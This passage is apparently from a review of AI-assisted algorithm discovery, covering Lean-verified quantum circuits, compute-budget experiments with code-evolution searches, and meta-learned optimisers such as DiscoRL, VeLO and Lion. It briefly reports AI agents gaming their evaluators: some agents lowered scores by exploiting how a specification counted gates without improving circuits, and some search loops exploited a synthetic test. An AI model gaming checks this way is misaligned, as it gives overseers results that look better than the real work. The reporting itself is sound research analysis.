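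Shirobokov and colleagues can explain most of that improvement. The baseline program describes each electron by its momentum, although the forces between particles depend on their positions. The new program converts the electrons to positions, applies the forces, and converts them back. Working with positions also lets it use the Pauli exclusion principle, which allows no more than two electrons at any one point, so it no longer has to allow for large numbers of electrons gathering in one place. It needs 12.8 times fewer steps, although each step takes 1.42 times as many T gates. Together with the smaller number of qubits, these changes account for nearly all of the improvement.

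The reduction for cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down many medicines, was 2.49-fold. The main idea in this case had already been partly published. Earlier researchers had considered giving each term in the calculation its own qubit, found this slightly worse than the usual compact encoding, and suggested mixing the two. The agents worked out a mixture that accounts for more than 95% of the reduction in T gates per step.

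The largest headline figure is a 290-fold reduction in the resources needed to compute the arcsine function, but formal proof contributed little to it. In the first stage, the agents used only a restricted type of circuit that ordinary computers can test within seconds. This stage reduced the resources by a factor of about 260, compared with a method published in 2018. The second stage allowed circuits that needed a Lean proof and saved another 11%.

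A proof also guarantees only that a result meets its specification. Some agents lowered their score by exploiting the way a specification counted one type of gate, without improving the circuit, and the researchers had to rewrite the specification. The size of each saving also depends on the baseline, which Google's researchers assembled from published work. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) notes that the figures are Google's own and that the company's announcement mentions no independent evaluation. But the specifications, programs and proofs are public, so other people can at least rerun the checks.

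A month earlier, researchers from Anthropic, Harvard and the company QuEra had reported quantum circuits designed by Anthropic's model Claude. According to The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*, these circuits use fewer qubits and fewer resource-intensive gates than the best published designs in seven of eight tasks. An evaluator program scored the circuits by testing them on samples of inputs. Such tests can show that errors are rare, but a circuit that passes may still fail on an untested input. The Lean proofs rule out such failures for Google's programs, as long as the specification describes the problem correctly.

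Each of Google's three chemistry and physics programs handles only one system, with a fixed number of particles and a fixed accuracy, but the techniques are less specialized. During the search, a second team used one team's proofs of intermediate results, and a third team then used them in its fusion program. People who design other quantum simulations can also read how the switch to positions works and try it themselves.

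## Experiments that vary the amount of compute

A checked proof or a valid packing shows that a search succeeded, but not whether it needed all the compute it used, or whether using the same compute differently would have worked as well. To find out, researchers have to keep the problem, the language model and the evaluator the same and change only the amount of compute or how the search uses it. Several groups have tried this with code evolution, and their results are relevant to an older argument about whether computing power matters more than human understanding.

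### The bitter lesson

The best-known statement of that argument is *The Bitter Lesson*, by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019). He wrote that, after 70 years of AI research, "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argued that because the cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, and methods that can use it then outperform the others. His two main examples of such methods are search and learning. Researchers, he wrote, tend to work as if the amount of computation available to them were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge of the problem would be one of the few ways to improve a system.

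People draw two claims from Sutton's essay. The first is that, over the years, general methods that improve with more computation beat methods built around hand-coded knowledge. The second, stronger claim is that someone who doesn't understand a problem can solve it just by trying more candidates. Sutton argues only for the first, and he still expects people to invent the general methods.

Experiments with budgets of tens or hundreds of dollars mostly test the stronger claim. They can't show what will happen when computation becomes a thousand times cheaper. Sampling from a language model also relies on human insight as well as volume, because the model has learned from code and mathematics that people wrote. Training it took a great deal of computation, which none of these budgets include. If a few samples from a good model match an elaborate search, that is a success for learning, one of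 Sutton's two general methods.

### Nine problems at $20 each

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve and two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 per method for each problem. ShinkaEvolve keeps several populations of programs, chooses which ones to build on, and has tens of adjustable settings. One of the simpler methods is plain random sampling. The other, sequential sampling, generates 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran successfully, adds their code and scores to the prompt, and generates 20 more. It starts over after ten rounds. Because it picks programs regardless of their scores, it lacks the selection that normally drives evolutionary search.

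All three methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained very little expert advice. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and random sampling did so on four.

The table shows five of the problems. The kissing number is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed the minimum-overlap problem, which involves splitting the numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of n. For each k, one counts the pairs in which the number from the first group is k larger than the number from the second. Erdős asked how small the largest of these counts can be, as a fraction of n.

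| Problem | Better result | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
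| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

The counts of six and four include two problems on which all three methods tied. Without the ties, sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve by four problems to three, and random sampling lost to it by five to two. Each ShinkaEvolve result comes from a single run, because running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem. ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery therefore had no clear advantage at this budget, but the experiment is too small to show that the methods are equally good.

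The comparison was probably fair to ShinkaEvolve. Robert Lange, its lead developer, helped with the runs, and the team adjusted some of its settings because it was not competitive with the defaults.

AlphaEvolve did better than all three methods on five of the nine problems. Its budget is unknown but was probably much larger, and it also had more expert help, so it is unclear whether the budget or the help explains its better results.

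Simple methods also did well outside mathematics. On ten problems in designing heuristics for hard optimisation tasks, each method wrote 50 programs per problem, and both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions, with 24 hours and one graphics processor for each, sequential sampling beat a specialised system called AIDE in six, but random sampling matched or beat it in only two. Random sampling works poorly when nearly every candidate fails, and first attempts at the competitions almost always crashed on some detail of the data. Gideoni and colleagues therefore had to add a step in which the model debugged its own programs.

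Expert hints may matter as much as the choice of method. On the 26 circles, ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 in all three runs with its standard prompt, but in only one of three with the plain prompt. This difference could easily be luck, since if the prompt had no effect, the four successes would still include all three standard-prompt runs one time in five. In an earlier version of the study, however, random sampling reached the same packing with only 1,000 programs when its prompt included a function that calculated the largest possible radii for given centres.

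### What a better formulation was worth

All the methods got exactly the same result on the uncertainty inequality, which suggested to Gideoni and colleagues that they had reached the limit of their search space. The problem concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. The problem is to find the largest constant C for which

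A(f) · A(f̂) ≥ C

holds for every even function f such that neither f nor f̂ is positive at zero. Any particular function that meets these conditions gives an upper bound on C, so the search is for a function with as small a product as possible.

Mathematicians had narrowed the search to functions of the form

f(x) = e^(−πx²) · [α₀H₀(z) + α₁H₄(z) + α₂H₈(z) + α₃H₁₂(z)], with z = √(2π) · x,

where the H's are standard polynomials called Hermite polynomials. These functions are their own Fourier transforms, so the product is just A(f)². A candidate is therefore a short list of coefficients. People had reached a bound of 0.3523 this way, and AlphaEvolve and the three methods in the comparison all lowered it to 0.3521.

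Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms instead of four. They also rescaled the polynomials, because very large coefficients make the calculation unstable. The leading coefficient of H₂₈, the last polynomial they needed, is 2²⁸, or about 268 million. With the same $20 per method, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods found a bound of 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as searching had achieved in the old formulation.

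Adding terms to a sum is a simple idea, but none of the searches could have tried it, because they could only propose coefficients for the form that people had chosen. In such a discovery, people decide what counts as a candidate and how to score it, and here that decision mattered more than the choice of search method. People also contributed much to AlphaEvolve's results. Novikov and colleagues say that most of their mathematical discoveries were on problems suggested by Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, who also advised on how to formulate them.

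A search could also propose formulations, but someone would then have to check that a good score in the new formulation still proved something about the original problem.

The evidence is also weaker than the size of the gain suggests, because Gideoni and colleagues enlarged the search space for only this problem. Their other tests shrank it, for example by limiting the circles' radii. Those tests show that a bad formulation can limit every method, but not how often a better one is available.

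The search saved people from having to find the eight coefficients themselves, but extra searching would probably have been wasted without the new formulation.

### Noisy scores and a majority vote

The evaluator was the problem in the search for agentic scaffolds, which lost accuracy on held-out questions. Gideoni and colleagues compared random sampling with ShinkaEvolve and ADAS. Each scaffold could make up to ten calls to GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, for every question in the AIME mathematics competition. Each search tested 50 to 90 scaffolds and scored each one by running it three times on the 30 questions from 2024.

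On the 2025 questions, all the selected scaffolds did worse than a simple majority vote. Ten re-runs of the winning scaffolds showed no real difference between ShinkaEvolve and random sampling. A run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat a run of the randomly sampled one with a probability of 0.49.

Chance can explain much of this. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's measured accuracy to half a percentage point would take more than 60 runs per question. With three runs, the standard deviation would be at least 2.2 points. At that level, the best-scoring of 50 equally good scaffolds would look about five points better than it was, an effect known as the optimiser's curse. The searches had used too much of their budget to generate new scaffolds instead of measuring each one more precisely.

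Their remedy was to give every scaffold a brief test and then re-test the most promising more thoroughly. Re-testing only the top 20% takes about half as much compute as testing all of them thoroughly. They also changed how they ranked the finalists, because an average can hide erratic behaviour. For example, suppose one scaffold always gets 20% of the questions right, while another gets 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the tenth time. The second has the higher average, at 20.8%, but usually scores lower. They therefore ranked scaffolds by the chance that a single run would beat a single run of every rival.

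With both improvements to the measurements, random sampling found a scaffold that kept its advantage on the 2025 questions. The scaffold did only about as well as a majority vote among ten answers, which a programmer could write in a few lines.

### Evidence that the search method matters

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve's components by removing them one at a time on two tasks, finding matrix multiplication schemes and finding kissing numbers, with three runs for each target. In one version, they removed evolution, so the system kept giving the language model the same starting program instead of the best programs found later. In another, they removed the background information from the prompt. On the matrix task, they also tried using only a small language model, stopping the system from improving its own prompts, and letting it rewrite only one part of the program. They report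 that every component made a significant difference.

This seems to conflict with the $20 comparison, where choosing good parents brought no clear benefit. One difference is the budget, which Novikov and colleagues show only as a fraction of an unstated total, so nobody can tell where $20 would fall on their curves. Building on earlier work may also help more on their tasks than on most. For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve gave each new program the best construction found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Later programs could specialise in small refinements to a good construction. The two simple methods passed on at most the code and scores of earlier programs. On the kissing number in 11 dimensions, they reached only 438, while people had already reached 592.

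More recent evidence suggests that building on earlier programs helps, and that a very simple search is enough to do this. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Jacob Beck, Philip Ogren and Ari Kobren of Oracle had a language model write a batch of edited versions of the best program so far. The best new version replaced that program if it scored at least as well. The search kept no other programs and made no special effort to find varied ones. The researchers compared this method with repeated sampling, in which the model always edits the original program, and gave both methods the same number of model calls.

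Hill Sampling did better on two of the three problems tested. On packing 26 circles, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top scores. The best run found its packing in the 14th round of 512 edits, after about four and a half hours on eight H100 graphics processors. Hill Sampling also produced the best results on minimum overlap, though repeated sampling came close on average. On sums and differences of sets, every method reached the same best score.

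The Oracle team then tried to improve the method on the minimum overlap problem by adding features from more elaborate systems, such as separate populations, deliberately varied parents and feedback from running the code. None gave a significant advantage, and most made the results worse. The team could have missed a small benefit, because it ran each method three times and used a different language model for each problem. Still, the results suggest that keeping the best program accounts for much of what evolutionary search adds.

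Another way to use computation is to train the language model during the search. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2026) presents TTT-Discover, which updates the model using the scores of its attempts and gives extra weight to the best ones. TTT-Discover achieved a better result on the minimum overlap problem than AlphaEvolve and Hill Sampling.

| Source of the bound on minimum overlap | Language model | Bound (lower is better) |
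|---|---|---|
| Record before AlphaEvolve | None | 0.380927 |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 | 0.380923 |
| Hill Sampling | Mistral Small, 24 billion parameters | 0.380898 |
| Hill Sampling | gpt-oss-20b, 20 billion parameters | 0.380882 |
| TTT-Discover | gpt-oss-120b, 120 billion parameters | 0.380876 |

The bounds in this table differ by at most about one part in 7,500. Changing the model improved Hill Sampling's bound by more than the gap that still separates it from TTT-Discover, which used a much larger model. The table therefore can't show how much of TTT-Discover's lead came from training.

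The Oracle team tested a different kind of training, which makes random changes to the model's weights and then moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. On the circle problem, this raised the average score of the programs but lowered the best score. A search needs only one exceptional program, and training for a good average can make a model write safer ones. TTT-Discover is designed to avoid this problem by emphasizing the best attempts, so the Oracle result doesn't count strongly against it.

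### Two thousand calls against two million programs

*The Little Scientist* (2026), by the independent researcher Travis Smith, describes a system of the same name whose results seem at first to show that careful reasoning can replace a huge search. A language-model agent has to state a hypothesis, predict the score, write code, run it, and compare the result with the prediction. When progress stalls, a second agent suggests a new way to look at the problem. The task was to write a program that finds the short DNA pattern to which a given protein binds. The score is the probability that a real binding sequence ranks above a decoy. The resulting program, DALE, scored 0.842 on 132 datasets, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool, and ran 11 times as fast.

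Smith contrasts the roughly 2,100 model calls behind this result with the 2,000,000 programs that FunSearch generated to find one admissible set. The ratio is weak evidence about which method is more efficient, because the problems and the units both differ. Each of Smith's calls was a whole working session that used 106,000 tokens (fragments of words) on average, and together the calls used 229 million. Spread over two million programs, that would be about 115 tokens each, perhaps enough for ten lines of code. Smith's search cost a few hundred dollars and FunSearch's cost $800 to $1,400, a gap far smaller than a factor of a thousand.

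Smith also tested whether the scientific method was responsible for the success. He made ten versions of the loop, most with some part removed, and ran each version ten times with 15 scored attempts per run. For comparison, he estimated the best score from 15 independent draws, each a single attempt by the same model with no memory of earlier ones.

Seven of the ten versions failed to beat independent draws made with the prompt that left out the scientific method. The full version averaged 0.794, against an expected 0.846 for the best of 15 draws, and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version had the shortest prompt, which contained only the problem, the scoring interface, a starting program and the last attempt. It averaged 0.890 and was the only version clearly better than both sets of draws that Smith collected. Like Hill Sampling, it suggests that a search can benefit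 from its earlier attempts without a complicated procedure.

That advantage disappeared in a held-out test on 53 real datasets. The best program from the shortest prompt scored 0.874, the best from the full version 0.877, and the best single draw 0.876. The loops had worked on 15 synthetic datasets, and some exploited the synthetic test. In one run, the score on the real datasets fell from 0.844 to 0.699 as the synthetic score rose to its maximum.

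Taking more independent draws also gave a worse result in one of the two sets. The program with the top synthetic score in a larger pool did worse on real data, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a draw that did well only on the synthetic test. The theory of heavy-tailed errors predicts that choosing from more candidates with a faulty evaluator can have this effect.

Smith concludes that his agents were sampling and recombining what the model had already learned. His evidence covers one model and one problem, and with ten runs per version he could reliably detect only large differences. The highest held-out score in his study, 0.882, came from a code-evolution run with added text to frame the problem. He repeated that run twice and got 0.805 and 0.702, so the first run alone could have made the method look much better than it was.

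### What more spending buys

In two of these studies, the search stopped improving long before its budget ran out. In the first phase of his project, Smith made 1,588 calls and got stuck. His test did not match real performance closely enough, and a fault deleted the detailed feedback before the agent could read it. After he fixed both problems and rewrote the prompt, the search reached its best score in about 50 calls, and the remaining 450 or so did not improve on it.

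The sums-and-differences problem in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* is similar. The best score came in the second round, and further sampling did not improve it. The starting program looked only at whole numbers below 250, whereas the best known sets are spread over a far larger range. In a separate run, the researchers removed that program, added a hint about the larger range, switched models and allowed each program more time. The score rose from 96% to 99% of AlphaEvolve's. Because they made these changes together, it is unclear which one helped.

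A compute budget also includes the time each program is allowed to run, which a count of model calls leaves out. The Oracle team found that raising this limit from five seconds to 20 could improve the results considerably. Someone who doubled the number of programs but kept the shorter limit might wrongly conclude that extra compute was useless.

It is less clear what happens at much larger budgets. Gideoni and colleagues expect simple methods to remain competitive. They cite 2026 work by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment on proofs of open mathematical statements and found a very simple pipeline competitive with AlphaEvolve. But a company that wants to solve a famous problem could spend much more than that.

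Unsolved problems are a harder test because nobody knows whether a solution is within reach. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reportedly tried GPT-6 Astra on 68 open problems posed by Erdős. The model reportedly solved two under a fixed budget and five across all attempts, at a cost of more than $220,000. If that sum covers all the attempts, each solution cost at least $44,000 on average, and most of the money was spent on problems that remained unsolved.

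The rise from two to five doesn't show how the number of solutions increases with spending. To work that out, we would need to know what the extra attempts cost, whether they used the same setup, and whether people chose the most promising problems to try again. Even if the attempts were identical, the total number of solutions would be a poor guide to how many problems could be solved with a larger budget. Suppose every problem had a 3% chance of being solved in each attempt. One attempt at each of the 68 problems would solve about two, and ten attempts at each would solve about 18. Suppose instead that four problems had a 50% chance each and the other 64 had a chance of one in a thousand. One attempt at each would again solve about two, but ten would solve only four or five. Repeating the attempts on the same problems would help to tell these cases apart, because in the second case nearly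 all the successes would come from the same four problems.

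## Experiments that vary the training data for learned update rules

Researchers searching for a training rule can vary the number and variety of tasks used to score it, as well as the amount of compute. If some rules work only on a narrow range of tasks because they were scored on a narrow range, then a rule scored on a wider range should keep more of its advantage on tasks not used in the search.

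### How a search produces an update rule

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. An *update rule* specifies how each weight changes after the network has processed some data. The simplest one is gradient descent:

new weight = old weight − α × g,

where g is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Adam, a very common choice, also keeps running averages of each slope and of its square.

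Reinforcement learning needs more than this, because the agent (the program that is learning) gets rewards instead of correct answers, and a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. Most hand-designed rules make the agent predict its future reward, then make an action more likely if it turned out better than predicted. The agent can also train each prediction on the next one, which is called bootstrapping, since the value of a state should equal the immediate reward plus the slightly discounted value of the next state.

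Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, replaced both parts with a neural network, which they called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). At each step of a game, LPG receives the reward, a signal for whether the game has ended, the discount factor and the probability that the agent gave to the action it took. It also receives the agent's predictions for the current state and the next one. Each prediction is a list of 30 numbers to which nobody has assigned a meaning. LPG processes the steps from last to first and outputs two targets, π̂ and ŷ. The agent's weights θ then move in the direction

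Δθ ∝ average of [π̂ ∇log π(a|s) − c ∇D(y‖ŷ)].

The first term makes action a more likely in state s when π̂ is positive and less likely when π̂ is negative. The second term pulls the prediction y towards its target ŷ. D measures the difference between y and ŷ, and c is a constant.

Meta-learning starts with random weights in LPG, so its first updates are useless. Many agents, each in its own environment, learn using the same rule. After several updates, the researchers measure how much reward the agents collect. Each update is an ordinary calculation, so the researchers can compute how a small change to the rule would have changed those rewards, and then adjust the rule to increase them. New agents replace the old ones at the end of their lifetimes, and the cycle repeats. When the search is over, the researchers freeze the rule and use it to train new agents.

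LPG's search used only 15 toy environments. In most, the agent collects objects on a small grid. In the others, its first choice determines a reward that comes many steps later. Even so, agents trained with the frozen rule beat human scores on 14 Atari games. Overall they did worse on Atari than agents trained with A2C, a standard hand-designed rule, although LPG had beaten A2C on most of the toy environments.

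As Oh and colleagues added toy environments to the search, the number of Atari games played above human level rose quickly. Toy environments with delayed rewards helped most. This was early evidence that varied training data makes a rule more general. The choice of inputs probably helped too, because LPG never receives the picture on the screen or the list of possible actions, so it can't depend on what a particular game looks like.

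### DiscoRL with 57 and 103 environments

Five years later, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published a much larger version, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. Its rule is again a neural network, which takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions and outputs the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should move towards. Most of the predictions again have no assigned meaning, but the researchers kept one conventional part, a prediction of each action's value. The rule also has a memory that carries over from one update to the next.

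Two runs of the search produced the update rules Disco57 and Disco103. The first run used the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. The second also used the 16 games of ProcGen, which generates new levels automatically, and the 30 three-dimensional tasks of DMLab-30.

Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that producing Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPUv3 cores, and that the Disco57 search reached its best rule after about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion in all. Each agent's lifetime was 20 to 200 million steps, so the search needed about as much play as three full-length training runs per game. That is a lot of computing, but not an absurd amount given how many training runs people use to develop a rule by hand.

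*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari and describes this as better than earlier hand-designed rules. On this scale, random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. The figure averages the middle half of the results, so a few games with very high scores can't dominate it. The agents started from scratch, but the search had used the same 57 games, so this was not a held-out test.

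ProcGen was a held-out test for Disco57, and the *Nature* paper reports that the rule beat all published methods there, including MuZero, DeepMind's strong planning system. Both rules were also tested on Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), which neither search had used. Disco103 matched Disco57 on Atari and did better on the other benchmarks. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero on Sokoban. Its gains on ProcGen and DMLab-30 could come from the use of those tasks in its search, so only the gains on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban are evidence of transfer.

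The comparison between Disco57 and Disco103 is the best evidence so far that more varied data makes a found method more general, but variety wasn't the only thing that changed. Disco57 took 64 hours on 1,024 cores. Disco103 had nearly twice that compute and nearly twice as many environments, and some of the new environments were harder. Oh and colleagues say that performance improves with the number, diversity and complexity of the environments and with the total amount of experience. Any of these could account for the difference between the two rules.

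One of their other experiments did hold the number of environments fixed. They ran the search on 57 grid worlds, similar to those used for LPG, instead of 57 Atari games, and the resulting rule did worse on Atari. So performance depends on more than the number of environments. But the comparison favoured the Atari-trained rule, since it was tested on the same games used in its search.

A better test would fix the total number of steps and compare a search that reuses the same environments with one that keeps getting new ones. Gaspard proposed this experiment but did not have the budget to run it.

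### What the predictions seem to mean

The 2020 team had not specified what LPG's 30 numbers should represent, so they tried to find out. They trained a small network to estimate the true value of a state from the numbers alone, and it did almost as well as a conventional value function. It could also estimate values at shorter time horizons, which a single conventional value can't provide. The search had apparently rediscovered value functions in a richer form. Two sets of predictions that started from different random numbers also became nearly identical, although no theorem guarantees this.

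Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL's predictions capture features of upcoming events that conventional predictions miss. Some indicate that a large reward is coming, and others indicate how undecided the agent will soon be about its actions. These findings show what information the predictions contain, but not why a rule that uses this information should train agents better, or what would happen in a kind of environment that nobody has tried.

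Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, notes that this analysis covered Disco57, and that nobody had explained how Disco103 uses its memory. He tested the memory on Catch, a small game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball, and multiplied all the rewards by various factors. With its memory intact, the rule trained good agents for every factor from a thousandth to a thousand. When he reset the memory to zero after each update, it succeeded only for factors from one to a thousand. So the memory somehow helps the rule cope with very small rewards. Resetting the memory made no such difference on a simplified version of Breakout, so this partial explanation doesn't apply to every game.

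### Disco103 outside its makers' benchmarks

Luo also compared Disco103 with hand-designed rules on small tasks, with mixed results. When a ball kept bouncing without the game restarting, Disco103 scored 0.94 and DQN, a well-known rule from the 2010s, scored 0.77. On a tracking task, DQN scored 0.96 and Disco103 scored 0.73. In a test of exploration, Disco103, DQN and A2C all stopped solving the task reliably beyond the same level of difficulty.

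One apparent strength of Disco103 came from a difference in how much old experience the rules stored. When Luo reversed the controls of Catch halfway through training, Disco103 recovered much better than DQN, which was keeping a larger store of old experience, most of it now misleading. When he gave both rules stores of the same size, DQN did slightly better.

Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested whether Disco103 transfers from agents that learn alone to agents that learn in teams. One test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. Agents trained with MAPPO, a hand-designed rule for teams, scored 18.5 with their usual partners but 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners, mostly because they got in the way less. On a task where simulated robots find their way to targets,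 MAPPO was ahead after 131,000 steps, but Disco103 overtook it when training lasted eight times as long. The two systems also had different networks and stored experience differently, so the results can't be credited to the update rule alone. They are still encouraging, because the search that produced Disco103 included no learning partners.

### GREMLIN and its random environments

If variety is what matters, people don't need to design the environments. Gaspard, an independent researcher, used random neural networks to define them. Each of his games lasts 128 steps. The state is a list of 32 numbers, and a random network calculates the next state from the current one and the agent's choice among four actions. Half of the reward depends on whether the agent's action matches that of a fixed random strategy, and half comes from another random network that scores the new state.

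Most random games are probably useless for training, so Gaspard screened them. He kept a game only if a version of DQN could learn to beat simple strategies, such as always choosing the same action. From the first 48 games that passed, he chose 16 and ran DiscoRL's procedure on them, starting from a random rule. The search used 225 million steps, about 1/150 as many as the search that produced Disco57, and took about 616 GPU hours.

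The learned rule trained better agents than the untrained rule on all 26 test games, including four generated games that the search had not used and six games designed by people. The table shows average scores on those six after 4 million steps.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
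| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN lost to DQN on all six games and to Disco103 on five. On the four unused generated games, it had closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. On the games designed by people, it closed only about 20% to 65% of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN. The rule therefore transferred well to new games from the same generator but much less well to other kinds of games. Sixteen games may not be very varied if they all reward the agent at every step and end after 128 steps. Acrobot, for example, requires the agent to build up momentum by swinging back and forth before it can succeed, and the generated games may rarely have required such preparation.

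The results may also be weak because the search was too short. Gaspard ran only one search, and his agents trained for at most a million steps each, compared with 200 million in DiscoRL. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether GREMLIN needed more variety or just more training.

Four of the environments in the table are Atari games that Disco103's search had included, yet DQN easily beat Disco103 on two of them. Gaspard's agents had small networks, received the contents of the console's memory instead of the picture, and trained for a small fraction of the usual time. Every environment in a training set is paired with a type of agent and a length of training, and a rule may depend on those as much as on the game.

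### VeLO and the edge of its training data

In the largest experiment of this kind, *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) meta-learned an optimiser, which is an update rule for networks that learn from examples. A network with a memory takes as input each block of weights in the model being trained, along with the current error and the fraction of training completed. It outputs the settings of a tiny second network, which calculates the step for each weight.

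They generated the training tasks automatically by combining different model types, datasets and sizes, then altered some further, for instance by lowering the numerical precision. They scored each version of the optimiser by the error left at the end of training and estimated which changes would reduce it, averaging over tens of thousands of tasks at a time. The search took four weeks on up to 4,000 TPUs, or about 4,000 TPU-months. Disco103's search took about 170 core-months, though the chips may not be comparable.

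VeLO is meant to work without tuning. On 83 small test tasks, it trained every model faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate, and on about half of them it was more than four times as fast. On more than 85% of the tasks, a single run of VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 runs of another optimiser, each with different settings. VeLO also did well on types of model it had not been trained on, including networks that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs.

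VeLO fell behind tuned optimisers on models with more than about 500 million weights, and few of its training tasks had used models even a twentieth of that size. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it did worse than an untuned optimiser that processed a quarter as much data per step. It also got worse as runs approached and passed 200,000 steps, the longest in its training. On one model of crystal energies, it was far better than the usual method up to about 150,000 steps, but its results deteriorated at 200,000 or more.

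VeLO's training tasks included a wide variety of model types, and it worked on many new types but failed on model sizes and training durations beyond the range of those tasks. This fits the idea that varying a feature of the training data helps mainly with new values of that feature. The evidence is only suggestive, because large models are harder to train anyway and nobody repeated the search with larger ones. VeLO also performed poorly on reinforcement learning, which its training tasks did not include. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot learned only to stand still.

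An independent re-evaluation, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), was less favourable than the original paper. Users must tell VeLO in advance how many steps a run will last, and the re-evaluation found its results sensitive to this number, so they have a setting to get right even though the method was advertised as having none. Metz and colleagues had already seen part of this problem in their tests on 620 tasks, where simply continuing a run past its planned end was the worst of the methods they compared in 52% of cases. The re-evaluation also found that no optimiser consistently reached the lowest error, and that VeLO did not reduce the training error faster than its rivals, although it did better on some measures of performance on new data.

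VeLO also depended on the software framework JAX, which *Pylo* notes had made it inaccessible to most practitioners. *Pylo* offers learned optimisers in the more popular PyTorch framework.

### Lion, an optimiser of a few lines

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) describes a search with the same purpose but a very different search space. Instead of adjusting the weights of a network, Google researchers used evolutionary search on short programs, starting from a version of Adam. The result, Lion, fits in three lines. If w is a weight, g its current slope and m a running average of past slopes, each step computes

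c = 0.9m + 0.1g

w ← w − α(sign(c) + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g.

The sign function keeps only the direction of c, so every weight moves by the same amount α, apart from the λ term, which shrinks large weights slightly. The numbers 0.9 and 0.99 are the usual defaults. Anyone who knows gradient descent can follow this, partly because people deleted redundant lines from the program that the search returned.

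Lion's search used much less compute than VeLO's, at about 3,000 TPU-days, or 100 TPU-months. It scored programs on small, quick tasks, so the winners might have failed on large ones. To reduce this risk, the researchers re-tested promising programs on progressively larger tasks before choosing one. They report that Lion worked well across different types of model and task, including ones far larger than those in the search.

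Later tests confirmed that Lion is general but cast doubt on whether it is better than other optimisers. In 2023, Jean Kaddour and colleagues trained two kinds of language model with a fixed amount of compute, and Lion's advantage disappeared against a baseline whose learning rate fell properly to zero. In 2024, Rosie Zhao and colleagues at Harvard compared several optimisers on language models of various sizes. All except plain gradient descent performed about equally well, including Lion and Adam.

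Lion uses less memory than Adam regardless of the benchmark. It stores one running average per weight, whereas Adam also stores an average of the squared slopes (*Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey*, 2025). For a model with 8 billion weights, at four bytes per number, this saves 32 gigabytes.

Lion generalized further than VeLO, though it is simpler and took far less search to find. One likely reason is that Lion leaves more choices to the user, who still sets the learning rate, its schedule and the value of λ, and can set them afresh for a model a thousand times larger than any in the search. VeLO makes those choices itself, based on the tasks it was trained on, which is convenient for similar tasks but leaves the user with little to adjust on others. When VeLO became unstable on language models, Metz and colleagues had to add a shrinking term like Lion's λ by hand, which gave users a setting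 to tune.

A short program can't do everything a network can. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compared several ways to find rules and concluded that symbolic formulas scale poorly to rules with memory or many inputs. The rules in DiscoRL and VeLO have both memory and many inputs. Researchers can sometimes search with a network and then write down a formula that captures what it learned. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* did this for a reinforcement-learning rule, but its network had to learn only one component of an otherwise known method.

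## Tests of methods found by AI research agents

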